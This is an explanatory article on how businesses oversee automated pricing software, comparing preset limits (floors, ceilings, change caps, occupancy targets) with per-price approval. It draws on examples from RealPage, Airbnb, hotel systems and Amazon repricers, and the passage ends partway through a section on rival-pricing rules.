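# Setting limits versus approving each price in automated pricing

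## How pricing software turns a recommendation into a price

Revenue-management software forecasts demand for things in limited supply, such as apartments, hotel rooms and airline seats, and recommends or sets their prices. Van Ryzin and Talluri (2005), in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, trace the practice to a handful of major airlines. Hotels, landlords and people with a spare room to let now use it too. None of them can sell last night's empty room or add rooms for a busy weekend, so they have to rely mainly on price to match guests to rooms.

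A business can oversee such software by setting limits and goals in advance and letting it price within them, or by approving each recommended price before it takes effect. Airbnb, the marketplace for short stays, introduced a tool for each approach in 2015. Price Tips suggests a price for each night, which the host has to accept by hand. Smart Pricing changes the price automatically within constraints the host sets. Both tools use the same machine-learning model, according to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Airbnb and MIT. Switching from one tool to the other therefore changes only how the host oversees prices.

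### From the night's data to a recommendation

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest provider of pricing software for US apartment buildings. The most detailed public account of its products is *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an antitrust complaint that the Department of Justice and ten states brought against RealPage and six large landlords. The Department and RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial, so the account consists of allegations, though many quote RealPage's own documents. The complaint describes YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), as they worked before the settlement.

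AIRM priced apartments in groups. A floor plan is a group of similar apartments, alike in size and in the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, that the software prices together. The landlord decides which apartments go into which group. Suppose that a building has 100 one-bedroom apartments in a single floor plan, at a rent of $2,000 a month. (The building and its numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is simpler than AIRM's.)

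Every night AIRM took in the building's records of leases, renewals and applications, along with private data from competing landlords. The lawsuit was mainly about that private data, and the settlement terms largely bar its use in the nightly calculation. Three trained models fed the forecast, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). One predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment. The other two predicted how likely a current tenant was to renew, one before the landlord had approved a renewal offer and the other after. RealPage retrained its models three or four times a year on leases from many landlords, then applied them to each building separately. In the invented building, 90 apartments have tenants and 20 of those leases are about to end. AIRM forecasts that 12 of the 20 tenants will renew, which would leave 82 apartments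 occupied.

The number of new tenants the building needs depends on its target occupancy, the share of apartments the landlord wants filled. RealPage's version of this setting, "sustainable capacity", is a number of apartments for each floor plan. Here the landlord has chosen 95, so the building needs 13 new leases. The forecast at $2,000 is only 12, so the software looks for a lower rent.

How much lower depends on price elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price:

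elasticity = percentage change in quantity sold ÷ percentage change in price

At an elasticity of −2, a 1% cut in rent brings in 2% more leases. Thirteen leases are 8.3% more than twelve, so the rent has to fall by about 4.2%, to $1,917. AIRM instead used a curve that estimated the number of leases at every rent, so it could find how far the rent could rise while still meeting the target, or the smallest cut needed to meet it. Even when a building was on track, AIRM would recommend a change if rents at competing buildings had changed.

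Elasticity also determines whether a higher price raises revenue. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 4% rise in rent loses 2% of the leases but still raises revenue by almost 2%. The Department of Justice calls demand for apartments relatively inelastic, meaning that few people stop renting when rents go up. A single building has less room to raise rents, because its renters can choose another building nearby.

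Elasticity is hard to estimate. Hotels charge most on the nights when most people want to come, so the raw records show high prices alongside high sales. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, dealt with this by using the software's non-binding recommendations and the delay before hotel managers changed their prices. An error in the estimate makes the recommended price wrong. If the true elasticity in the invented building is −1, the rent has to fall by more than 8% to fill the last apartment, so the recommended cut of 4% will leave it empty.

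The vendor's built-in rules may then change the result. AIRM, for instance, would not recommend a rent below a minimum that it derived from competing buildings. The result after these rules is the recommendation, which is the first number the property manager sees. In the invented building, no vendor rule applies, and the recommendation is $1,917.

A hotel's software goes through similar steps for many more prices. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels, mostly at resorts, with about 50 rooms each. The algorithm used bookings, weather, local events, public holidays, the hotel's reputation and competitors' prices to recommend a separate price for each room and arrival date. The data contain almost 6 million daily observations over about 14 months, or roughly 1,500 prices per hotel per day. The hotels are family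 businesses whose managers spend a small part of their week on pricing.

### From the recommendation to the published price

Each morning, a property manager using AIRM could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different figure. RealPage asked managers to finish by 9:30. A pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee, then put the agreed rents into effect within an hour and took any dispute to the manager's superior. Landlords could also switch on auto-accept, which let changes within set limits take effect without review.

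The hotel managers had no set time to review prices and could choose whether to log in on a given day. The dashboard showed the current price next to the recommended one. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to set any other price they had to open another screen and type it in. Garcia and colleagues found that, on average, the recommendation for a given room and date changed once every seven days, while the manager changed the actual price once every 35 days.

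When nobody acted in the hotels, the old price stayed, whereas under Smart Pricing the new price takes effect unless the host stops it. A busy or forgetful person therefore ends up with outdated prices if they have to approve each one, and with the software's prices if they only set limits.

The price a person decides on can still change before a customer sees it. AIRM used the floor plan's rent as a base to calculate a rent for each apartment, start date and lease length. It adjusted for the view, the floor level and how long the apartment had been empty. It also adjusted for when leases would end. If too many apartments were likely to become available in twelve months, a twelve-month lease would cost more than an eleven- or thirteen-month one. This last adjustment could only raise rents. AIRM made all these adjustments after the manager's decision, even when the manager had rejected the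 recommendation, so a manager who insisted on $2,000 had set only the base for calculating the rent on each lease.

In other cases, too, later adjustments can change the price, though they affect the user's control less. The hotels' managers set an index price, to which each booking channel could add a surcharge or apply a discount. Airbnb tells hosts in *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023) that prices will stay between their minimum and maximum unless they have also set discounts or promotions, so the hosts themselves choose the adjustments that can take a price outside those limits.

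### Three ways to change the price

A user can influence the calculation, limit its result, or accept or reject an individual result. The table shows how each of these affects the same night's calculation in the hypothetical building.

| What the landlord does | Recommendation | Base rent that takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | $1,917 | $1,917 |
| Shapes the calculation: lowers target occupancy from 95% to 94% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
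| Restricts the result: sets a floor of $1,950 in advance | $1,917 | $1,950 |
| Rejects the result: keeps yesterday's rent | $1,917 | $2,000 |

Lowering the target to 94 and rejecting the recommended cut both give a rent of $2,000, but the rejection applies to only one day, while the new target is used in every later calculation. With a target of 94, the building needs only the 12 new leases already forecast, so the software doesn't recommend a cut. After a rejection, the software runs again that night, and if nothing else has changed, the manager will see another recommended cut in the morning.

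The three actions also differ in how well the landlord can predict the resulting rent. A landlord who rejects a recommendation can name the base rent that will replace it. Setting a floor tells the landlord the lowest rent the software can produce, but not how far above the floor the rent will be. Changing a target has the least predictable effect, because the resulting rent depends on a forecast and an elasticity that the landlord did not estimate. It is also the only one of the three that changes the software's objective.

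Pricing products differ in which powers they give users. Airbnb lists three controls for Smart Pricing: the price range, an override for any unbooked date, and an off switch. These restrict or replace the software's price but don't change how the software calculates it. With Price Tips, Airbnb shows a suggestion beneath the price the host has typed in, and the host's price stands unless the host changes it (Airbnb 2022). AIRM let landlords restrict the price, replace it, and change the calculation. They could choose floor plans and sustainable capacity, and ask RealPage to add or remove buildings from the list of competitors.

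### The case for each design

Limits save labour because a person sets them once and they apply to every later price, including those nobody would have had time to check. They also apply in the same way to every apartment, however busy the day is. Holtz and colleagues explain that Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing to help hosts adopt its recommendations in bulk, after Price Tips had required them to accept prices by hand.

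Garcia and colleagues estimated the size of the labour problem by fitting a model to the nine hotels' records and calculating how much the hotels lost by charging the wrong price. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' decisions reduced the expected loss by only 1 to 2%. Letting the algorithm set every price would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About four-fifths of that gain came from changing prices more often. These results come from a simulation, and no hotel tried full delegation. Because the simulation had no user-set limits, it shows the value of frequent price changes but offers little guidance on where to set a floor or ceiling.

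Approval lets managers use knowledge that the software lacks. RealPage told property managers that they could reject a recommendation because of nearby construction or renovation work in the building, which its model could not take into account. A hotel manager might know that the chef is on leave. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the hotel managers' private information was potentially very precise, but that they seldom used it because doing so took time and attention. Full delegation ignores that information, yet in their simulation it still does better than approval at almost every level of manager knowledge they tried. The argument for approval is therefore strongest where a manager has few prices to check and knows something about each that the software does not.

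Approval also leaves a named person responsible for each price. Ikeda (2024), of the Japanese company Recruit, writes in *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization* that setting prices by hand takes labour and limits revenue, but that the staff who run a pricing system must still answer for its prices and may find it hard to trust one that is far from what they charged before. With limits, someone is responsible for the range but may never have seen the price. Some vendors combine the two, applying changes within a range automatically and requiring a person to approve any change outside it.

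Neither design guarantees that the user's judgment affects the price. A range can be so wide that the software picks every price, and a manager can click "accept" every morning without reading the recommendations. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final floor plan price was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40 and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. The Department of Justice also found that more than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation. The managers may have mostly agreed with the software, or they may have disagreed and found it too much trouble to move further from its recommendation. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but the distinction is central to comparing limits with approval, because the comparison depends on how easily each design lets the user get a price different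 from the one the software would have chosen.

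## Setting floors, ceilings and limits on price changes

A user who sets limits decides in advance which prices to rule out. The user chooses a floor, then a ceiling, then a limit on how far the price may move in a day or a week. The user then decides what happens when a recommendation goes past a limit, and sets a date to review the limits.

### Choosing a floor

A floor usually starts from cost. On the Amazon Seller Forums, an Amazon moderator gave a seller a formula for the minimum price: the item's cost, plus Amazon's fees, plus the minimum profit the seller wants. If the fee is a percentage of the price, it depends on the floor, so the seller has to solve for the floor:

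floor = (item cost + minimum profit) ÷ (1 − fee rate)

For an item that costs £10, with a minimum profit of £2 and a fee of 15%, the floor is £14.12. A seller who adds 15% to £12 gets a floor of £13.80, which leaves a profit of only £1.73.

Cost is a less obvious guide for a room, because a night that goes unsold can't be sold later. TravelNest's *How do I turn on Smart Pricing feature?*, a help page for owners of holiday homes, describes the minimum price in two ways. One is the sum of fixed costs such as the mortgage, the costs of each booking such as laundry, and a slight profit margin. The other is the price the owner would "rather take than having no booking at all". The two can be very different. Suppose the fixed costs come to £70 a night and each booked night costs another £30. The sum gives a floor a little above £100. But the owner pays the £70 whether or not anyone stays, so any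 price above £30 is better than leaving the room empty. The owner still has to earn back the fixed costs over the year, but can do that on busy nights.

A higher floor makes sense when a cheap booking would block a higher-paying one. This matters most for apartments, because a lease ties up the apartment for months. Suppose a landlord expects to rent an apartment for $2,000 a month after leaving it empty for one more month. Waiting would bring in $22,000 over the next twelve months. A tenant who moves in today would have to pay about $1,833 a month to match that, so that is the lowest rent worth accepting on a one-year lease.

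Shoppingfeed's *How to set a minimum / maximum price on your products for Amazon* suggests that sellers with thousands of products and no cost data in their pricing system multiply the current price by 0.6 for the minimum and by 1.5 for the maximum. This is quick but doesn't account for cost. An item bought for £70 and listed at £100 gets a minimum of £60, so the software can sell it at a loss while staying within the limits.

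### Choosing a ceiling

Many users set no ceiling because a price that is too high usually just loses the sale, while one that is too low loses money on every sale. But customers may resent a very high price even if nobody pays it, and in an emergency it may be illegal. After fires broke out in Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, California's attorney general reminded residents that the law bans price gouging during a state of emergency. Airbnb then blocked hosts in two counties from charging more than 10% above their pre-fire prices, according to Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During LA Fires* (2025). Hosts who tried to exceed the limit got an error message.

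Past prices are a reasonable place to start. To set a ceiling, a hotel might take the highest price it has charged on a comparable busy date and add some allowance for a busier one. A ceiling that suits most of the year will be too low for a festival weekend, but raising it all year would weaken it on every other date, so it is better to price the festival dates separately.

### Limiting the size of each change

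A floor and a ceiling still let the price jump from one to the other overnight, which a change limit prevents. Let P be the previous price, R the recommendation, F the floor and C the ceiling. Let u and d be the largest rise and fall allowed, written as fractions (0.03 for 3%). Then:

lowest allowed price = max(F, P(1 − d))

highest allowed price = min(C, P(1 + u))

The software charges R if R is between these two prices. If R is below both, it charges the lowest allowed price, and if R is above both, it charges the highest.

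In the invented building from the previous section, the rent was $2,000 and the software recommended $1,917. Suppose the landlord has set a floor of $1,950, a ceiling of $2,400 and a change limit of 3% a day in each direction. A 3% cut would take the rent to $1,940, but the floor is higher, so the lowest allowed rent is $1,950. The highest is $2,060, a 3% increase. The recommendation is below this range, so the rent becomes $1,950.

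RealPage's auto-accept feature came with default limits on price changes of 3% a day and 8% a week, according to the Department of Justice's complaint. Landlords could change both, and RealPage's advisers encouraged wider limits. A weekly limit adds a term to each side of the range: the price a week ago, raised or lowered by 8%.

Suppose the software keeps recommending a rent far above $2,000, and each day the rent rises as far as the limits allow. It goes up to $2,060 on the first day and $2,121.80 on the second. Another 3% on the third day would make it $2,185.45, but the weekly limit stops it at $2,160. Without the weekly limit, the rent could rise 23% in seven days.

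Each week's limit is calculated from the previous week's rent, so the increases compound. The table shows the highest possible rent at the end of each week with the weekly limit alone and with each of two ways to stop the rent from continuing to rise.

| End of week | 8% weekly limit only | With a $2,400 ceiling | With a cap of 10% above the starting rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,160 | $2,160 | $2,160 |
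| 2 | $2,333 | $2,333 | $2,200 |
| 3 | $2,519 | $2,400 | $2,200 |
| 4 | $2,721 | $2,400 | $2,200 |

With a weekly limit of 8%, a $2,000 rent can rise by 36% in four weeks and could be above $5,000 after twelve. A working forecast would recommend cuts long before that, because nobody would be applying for the apartments, but if the forecast is wrong, the limit only slows the error. Four weeks of 8% cuts would likewise bring the $2,000 rent down to $1,433.

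A user can calculate a limit on price changes from how often someone checks the prices. A landlord who checks every four weeks and wants the rent to rise by no more than 10% between checks needs a weekly limit of 1.10^(1/4) − 1, or about 2.4%. That is less than a third of RealPage's default.

The alternative is to measure every change from a fixed price, as in the table's last column. According to Skift, Airbnb's rule after the Los Angeles fires worked this way, so a $100 room could never go above $110 while the rule applied. Guesty's *Price increase restrictions for Airbnb listings in Los Angeles*, a help page from a company that makes software for property managers, describes the restriction as 10% per update. It advises hosts who want to go from $100 to $200 to raise the price in steps of less than 10%, at least 24 hours apart. Eight steps are enough to double the price in about a week.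 The two pages may describe the rule at different times, but in either case a 10% limit on each update does very little to prevent price gouging.

The effect of a weekly limit also depends on how the week is counted. If the count restarts every Monday, the software can raise the rent by 8% from Friday to Sunday and by another 8% from Monday to Wednesday, which takes a $2,000 rent to $2,333 in six days. Comparing each day's price with the price seven days earlier prevents this.

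Tight limits on price changes are a problem when the price ought to move quickly. If a concert doubles what guests will pay for a $100 hotel room, software limited to raising the price 10% a day needs eight days to reach $200, and the hotel may have sold the room for less by then. A limit on price cuts can also leave a room empty because the price falls too slowly. A landlord with two months to find a tenant can use much tighter limits than a hotel with three nights left to fill.

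### When a recommendation goes past a limit

The software can move the price as far as the limit permits, keep the old price and refer the recommendation to a person, or stop selling the product.

RealPage offered a variant called partial auto-accept, which moved the price as far as the limit allowed. In the complaint's example, the software recommends a 5% increase under a 4% daily limit, and the price rises 4%. A $2,000 rent would rise to $2,080 instead of the recommended $2,100. Under ordinary auto-accept, it would stay at $2,000 until a manager decided.

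Partial auto-accept delays large changes but doesn't alert anyone to them. If the software still recommends $2,100 the next morning, the remaining rise is less than 1%, so it goes through in full. The rent has then risen 5% in two days under a 4% limit, and no manager has looked at it. This is a weakness because a very large recommendation is more likely than a small one to come from bad data or something unusual in the market. A user who wants to hear about those cases should have the software hold the price, or at least send an alert whenever it applies only part of a recommendation.

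At the other extreme, a landlord could set the auto-accept limits to 0%, so that every recommended change needed approval before it took effect.

Amazon deactivates listings with pricing errors. A seller on the Amazon Seller Forums posted the company's explanation after Amazon deactivated a yarn listing. The explanation's examples of pricing errors include a price below the seller's own minimum or above the seller's own maximum. Deactivation prevents sales at the wrong price, but the seller also loses all sales at the right price until someone corrects the listing.

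Limits can also contradict each other, so that no price satisfies all of them. Suppose a manager overrides the rent and types $200 instead of $2,000. The $1,950 floor doesn't stop this, because in this building it applies only to the software's own prices. The next day, the floor allows no rent below $1,950 and the change limit allows none above $206 (3% above $200), so one must take priority. If it's the change limit, the rent goes to $206 and then needs about 30 weeks at 8% a week to get back to $2,000. If it's the floor, the rent returns to $1,950 at once. Limits can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake, for example when a landlord raises the floor well above the current rent.

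A programmer can settle this question without meaning to. One common way to code the formula is to take the smaller of the recommendation and the highest allowed price, and then the larger of that result and the lowest allowed price. When the range is empty, this code returns the lowest allowed price, here $1,950. With the two steps swapped, it returns the highest allowed price, $206. Neither version keeps the price between the floor and ceiling in every case. Suppose the landlord lowers the floor to $1,700 and the ceiling to $1,800 while the rent is $2,000. The first version then charges $1,940 (3% below $2,000), which is above the ceiling.

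It is safer to apply the change limits first and the floor and ceiling last. The order makes no difference when some price satisfies all the limits, but when none does, this order gives priority to the user's floor and ceiling. The only remaining contradiction is a floor above the ceiling, which the software should refuse to save.

### Setting a date to revisit the limits

Costs and markets change, but a limit stays the same until the user changes it. The seller with the £14.12 floor was sure of a £2 profit on an item that cost £10. If the supplier raises the price to £13, a sale at the floor brings in £12 after the fee and loses £1. The price is still within the limit, so the software gives no warning. A review every few months will catch this eventually, but a new supplier price or a change in fees should prompt a check straight away.

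Old limits can also remain in a system the user has forgotten about. Many Amazon sellers use a repricer, a program that adjusts their prices in response to competitors, and may have a minimum price stored both there and in their Amazon account. Aura, a company that makes a repricer, says its software can access only its own limits. If the minimum in the Amazon account is higher, Aura can send a price that is within its own range but below that minimum, and Amazon then reports a pricing error.

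### How Amazon and Airbnb apply minimum and maximum prices

Amazon has its own repricer, Automate Pricing. A seller picks a rule, such as matching the lowest price on Amazon, and applies it to chosen products. Amazon requires a minimum price for each product and recommends, but doesn't require, a maximum. If the seller leaves the maximum blank, the tool keeps the price from going "significantly higher than recent prices", according to Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?*. Amazon then chooses the ceiling, and the seller can't tell from that wording what it is. Even when the seller sets a maximum, the tool checks the price against Amazon's own high-price limits.

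The tool usually updates prices in less than 15 minutes. A rule change can take up to an hour to reach every product, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*. The tool keeps a 30-day history of its changes, so a seller who reviews prices every three months needs to save the earlier records.

A host who turns on Airbnb's Smart Pricing has to enter a minimum and a maximum price, according to Airbnb's *Smart Pricing*. Airbnb applies discounts after the minimum, so with a $100 minimum and a 20% weekly discount, a guest staying a week could pay $80 a night. A host who wants at least $100 a night after that discount has to set the minimum at $125, which is $100 divided by 0.8. Host Tools, a separate program for hosts, applies the minimum after its price rules. In an example from Krones's *How do I set a minimum price on my listing?*, discount rules would lower the price of a $350 home to $80,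 but a $100 minimum keeps it at $100.

Smart Pricing ignores any separate weekend price a host has set, though the minimum still applies at weekends, according to *How Smart Pricing Works*, an older post by Airbnb staff. Hosts with several properties can use rule-sets, which apply a package of prices and booking conditions to chosen dates. A rule-set overrides Smart Pricing on those dates, according to Airbnb. The company may also switch the tool off during disasters or political unrest, according to its help page *Slimme Tarieven tijdens rampen en noodsituaties*. The price then stops adjusting, and the host has to change it by hand.

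### When a limit is missing or fails

In 2011 a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen worked out what the two sellers' software was doing by watching their prices change. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Ten rounds took bordeebook's price from about $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's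 followed it down to $134.97.

Each rule makes some sense on its own. profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed to charge more than profnath. Under the two rules, prices starting from $134.97 take 51 rounds to reach the peak, so they may have been rising for about seven weeks before either seller noticed.

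A ceiling set by either seller would have stopped both prices from rising indefinitely. If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, profnath would have settled at $199.66. A change limit of 8% a week would still have let bordeebook's price double about every nine weeks. The mistake probably cost the sellers little, because nobody was likely to buy the book at those prices.

Prices set too low by mistake cost sellers much more than prices set too high, because customers rush to buy. On the evening of 12 December 2014, a fault in the repricing software RepricerExpress cut the prices of many sellers' goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. The company needed about an hour to stop sending wrong prices and several more to restore the old ones. Go2Games, a video games retailer, shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers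 badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Another merchant reported losing £100,000 of stock within two hours, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*.

Amazon cancelled the vast majority of the orders. Sellers who paid Amazon to store and post their goods were most at risk, because Amazon could send out an order before the seller had seen it. A seller commenting on the report by ChannelX (2014), a news site for online sellers, said their own packing team would have noticed the price and held the parcel.

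The cause remains uncertain. Fortune (2014) blamed a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts. RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said only that a problem had caused the software to send incorrect prices and that the company was investigating. A columnist wrote in Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* that the software should never have gone below a seller's minimum but had somehow ignored this safeguard. A loop can't be the whole explanation for products that had a minimum, because a working floor would have stopped the cuts there.

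If a repricer fails, the floor stored in it can fail too, but a second floor enforced by a different company at the point of sale can still catch the error. Amazon had told UK sellers about such a rule the week before. From 14 January 2015, they could no longer opt out of all its pricing-error checks at once. They would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply its default rules. Doherty also urged sellers to keep Amazon's pricing alerts switched on.

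Some vendors now advise against storing limits at Amazon. Aura, for example, says they are hard to delete and may clash with its own. Leaving them out avoids the false alarms described earlier but removes the check that would catch a fault in Aura. Keeping limits in both places takes more work because the seller has to update them together. After the RepricerExpress error, one person commented on ChannelX that entering a minimum for thousands of existing listings one by one would take weeks.

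The second floor also has to be one that the repricer can't change. The columnist in Practical Ecommerce suggested that Amazon might let only sellers change the minimum and maximum. Amazon's developer guide, *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API*, shows how a program can set both limits in the same request that assigns a product to a pricing rule. This is convenient for a seller with thousands of products, but if a repricer has permission to change the limits at Amazon, a fault could lower the floor and the price together.

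### Limits that never bind and floors that always do

Eva, another company that sells software to Amazon merchants, says that sellers can't remove a minimum and maximum price from Amazon once they have set them. It suggests that the only way around this is to make the range so wide that it never causes a pricing error. Limits that wide still appear in the seller's account, but they don't rule out any price the software is likely to produce.

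A limit that has never taken effect isn't necessarily too wide, since a floor meant to catch rare errors should seldom be needed. A better test is to work out what would happen if the software charged the floor price until somebody noticed:

possible loss = (usual price − floor) × units sold before someone steps in

For a seller with 500 units that usually cost £20 each, a floor of £12 limits the loss to £4,000 even if every unit sells at that price. With a floor of a penny, the loss could reach almost £10,000. If the seller couldn't bear the loss, the floor is too low, however rarely the price reaches it.

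A floor that takes effect most of the time acts as a fixed price. In *Smart Pricing*, a thread on Airbnb's community forum, Judy522 asked why every available night was priced at $100 when the limits were $100 and $200. Another host replied that the minimum was probably above most of the prices the software would have chosen. If so, the floor fixed the price at $100 and the software's forecast had no effect.

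TravelNest's *Keeping your pricing competitive with Smart Pricing* gives an example with a £110 minimum, where 473 upcoming dates are priced above demand and only 35% of nights are competitive. TravelNest presents the minimum as too high, which is right only if its demand estimate is accurate and the owner would prefer a cheap booking to an empty house. An owner who would rather leave the house empty has set the floor correctly and should expect it to take effect often.

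Sometimes the pricing rule may push the price down. In Amazon Seller Forums' *Automate pricing going straight to minimum price*, a seller describes listing an item with a range of £35.99 to £39.99. The tool went straight to £35.99, the lowest price the seller would accept, although the next cheapest offer was £45.99. The seller asked whether this was a known fault, and another seller suspected that Amazon had designed it that way. Neither had evidence of the cause.

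Competitors can also drive a price down to its floor on purpose. One reader of ChannelX recalled a seller who had phoned a radio programme after the RepricerExpress error. The caller said he lowered his prices so that rivals' repricers would follow, then raised them again once the rivals had sold out at a thin margin. Because a competitor could use this tactic to make a seller's whole stock sell at the floor price, a seller who uses a repricer should set a floor they would accept for all of their stock, not just for a single unit.

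## Setting the goals and inputs that shape recommendations

A floor or ceiling affects a price only when the recommendation goes past it. A user can also change the recommendations themselves by adjusting strategy parameters, such as the occupancy target or the list of competitors. Changing one parameter can move the price on every date, including dates when the user was happy with the old price, and the user often can't predict by how much.

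### Target occupancy

RoomPriceGenie, a pricing system for hotels, starts with a target occupancy of 80%, which the hotel can change for each month. The software combines the target with the booking window, which is how long before arrival guests usually book. RoomPriceGenie's *Occupancy Strategy* gives the example of a hotel that expects to have half its bookings by 14 days before arrival. With an 80% target, it should be 40% full at that point. The software raises the recommended price if the hotel is fuller than that and lowers it if the hotel is emptier.

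Suppose the hotel is 42% full with 14 days to go. With a target of 80%, it is ahead of schedule and the price rises. With a target of 90%, it should already be 45% full, so the price falls. RoomPriceGenie advises against targets of 90% or more because they usually lower prices too much.

A simple demand curve shows how large the cut can be. Take an invented hotel with 100 rooms, where on an ordinary night:

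rooms sold = 180 − 0.8 × price

Revenue is highest at $112.50, when the hotel fills 90 rooms. Suppose the software looks for the price that brings in the most revenue while still meeting the target. Any target above 90% then forces the price below $112.50, and the best price is the highest one that meets the target:

best price = (180 − target) ÷ 0.8

With an occupancy target of 92%, the best price is $110. Raising the target to 96% lowers the price to $105. The hotel fills four more rooms, but revenue falls from $10,120 to $10,080. If each occupied room costs $30 to clean and service, the hotel is $160 a night worse off.

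A floor above the new price cancels the change. The table shows what happens on an ordinary night with two different floors.

| Target | Floor | Recommendation | Price charged | Rooms sold (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | none | $110 | $110 | 92 |
| 96% | none | $105 | $105 | 96 |
| 96% | $108 | $105 | $108 | 93.6 |
| 96% | $110 | $105 | $110 | 92 |

With the $110 floor, a manager who raises the target sees no change on ordinary nights and may conclude that the setting does nothing. But the target also applies on Saturdays, when guests are less sensitive to price. Suppose the number of rooms the hotel sells on a Saturday is 156 − 0.4 × price. Filling four more rooms requires cutting the price from $160 to $150, which reduces revenue by $320. The floor is far below both prices, so it doesn't prevent the cut.

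Other settings also change how much the target affects prices. RoomPriceGenie's aggressiveness setting determines how strongly prices respond to occupancy. At zero, the number of rooms sold doesn't affect prices, so changing the target shouldn't either. The software also adjusts a whole month's prices when the month is ahead of or behind its target. A concert night in a quiet month can therefore end up too cheap, and the hotel has to raise that night's price separately.

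Hotels can steer prices even through a setting that seems purely factual, such as the cost of a room. RoomPriceGenie asks for the variable cost of an occupied room and cuts prices more cautiously when that cost is high. It recommends entering at least half the minimum price, and suggests raising the figure if its price recommendations are low. A hotel with a $110 minimum would enter $55 or more, even if servicing a room costs only $30.

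### Competitors and market position

Many hotels set their prices by comparing them with their neighbours'. In Cloudbeds, another hotel system, the user sets where the hotel's price should usually sit relative to the competitor median, from 75% below it to 100% above, according to Cloudbeds' *Configure Room Hierarchy & Rate Rules in Revenue Intelligence*. The software then adjusts this base rate for demand.

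Suppose five competitors charge $90, $100, $110, $120 and $150. The median is $110, so a hotel that wants to charge 5% more than the median gets a base rate of $115.50. If the manager decides that the $90 hotel isn't a real competitor and removes it, the median of the other four is $115 and the base rate rises to $120.75. The manager has raised the price by $5.25 without changing a price setting, and the shorter list will also affect every later date.

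Some systems give more weight to certain competitors. With equal weights, the average of the five prices is $114, and doubling the weight of the $150 hotel raises it to $120. An average is also more vulnerable to bad data than a median. If the $150 hotel mistakenly lists its rooms at $1,500, the average jumps to $384, while the median stays at $110. To deal with such errors afterward, IDeaS, a large supplier of hotel revenue-management software, added a way for users of its G3 system to exclude a competitor's past prices, going back up to 180 days, according to the company's *Improvements & Innovations* (2025).

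The vendor's default list of comparison hotels may not suit the hotel. PriceLabs' *Recommended Hotel Pricing Settings to Maximize Revenue Performance* recommends a default that uses the ten nearest hotels, but a luxury hotel surrounded by hostels would do better to compare itself with luxury hotels across town.

A limit can also depend on competitors' prices. Cloudbeds lets users set an ordinary minimum rate and also limit how far their rate may fall below the competitor median. If a hotel allows 20% below a median of $110, its lowest rate is $88. If competitors cut their prices until the median is $70, that limit drops to $56. Only the ordinary minimum, which is a fixed amount, stops the hotel's rate from continuing to fall with the median.

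### Base prices and seasonal adjustments

Cloudbeds users can raise or lower the base rate for each weekday and each month. With the $115.50 base rate, a 20% increase on Saturdays and a 10% increase in July, a July Saturday costs $152.46 if the software multiplies the adjustments, or $150.15 if it adds the percentages first. The difference grows with larger adjustments.

A manual adjustment can also duplicate one the software already makes. Cloudbeds lets users adjust prices by how far ahead a guest books, but recommends leaving these adjustments at 0% in most cases because its optimiser handles this automatically. A manager who adds a 10% discount for the last week before arrival may be discounting rooms the software has already made cheaper.

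Defaults can hide such adjustments. PriceLabs designed four of its settings, including last-minute prices and a premium for distant dates, mainly for single homes, and it advises hotels to disable them. These settings are active by default even when their switches look off. To disable last-minute prices, the user has to turn the switch on and then choose "No last minute adjustment". PriceLabs has applied its hotel settings automatically to hotel accounts created after 23 January 2026, but hotels with older accounts have to make the changes themselves.

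### Rules for responding to a rival's price

Online sellers often use a rule that ties their price directly to a rival's. Amazon lets sellers price below, at or above a reference price. This can be the lowest price on Amazon, the lowest price elsewhere or the price of the Featured Offer, which is the offer Amazon displays most prominently. Sellers can also choose a rule that changes the price based on how many units they have sold in a given period.

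*Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) surveys 185 repricing tools from 130 companies, relying on the companies' own descriptions. Some tools find competing products automatically and let the seller exclude a rival that charges very low prices. Others let the seller choose a goal, such as selling stock quickly or making more profit on each unit. Prisync, one of the tools, can combine a rule for responding to rivals with a price floor. In one example, the seller charges €5 more than the cheapest competitor but never less than €5 above cost. If the item costs €30 and the cheapest rival charges €28, the first rule sets a price of €33 and the floor raises it to €35.

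The result also depends on the rival's rule, as the two sellers of *The Making of a Fly* discovered. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repricer's dashboard affects the rules people choose. They recruited participants online in December 2025 and paired them as competing sellers. The analysis covers 483 pairs.

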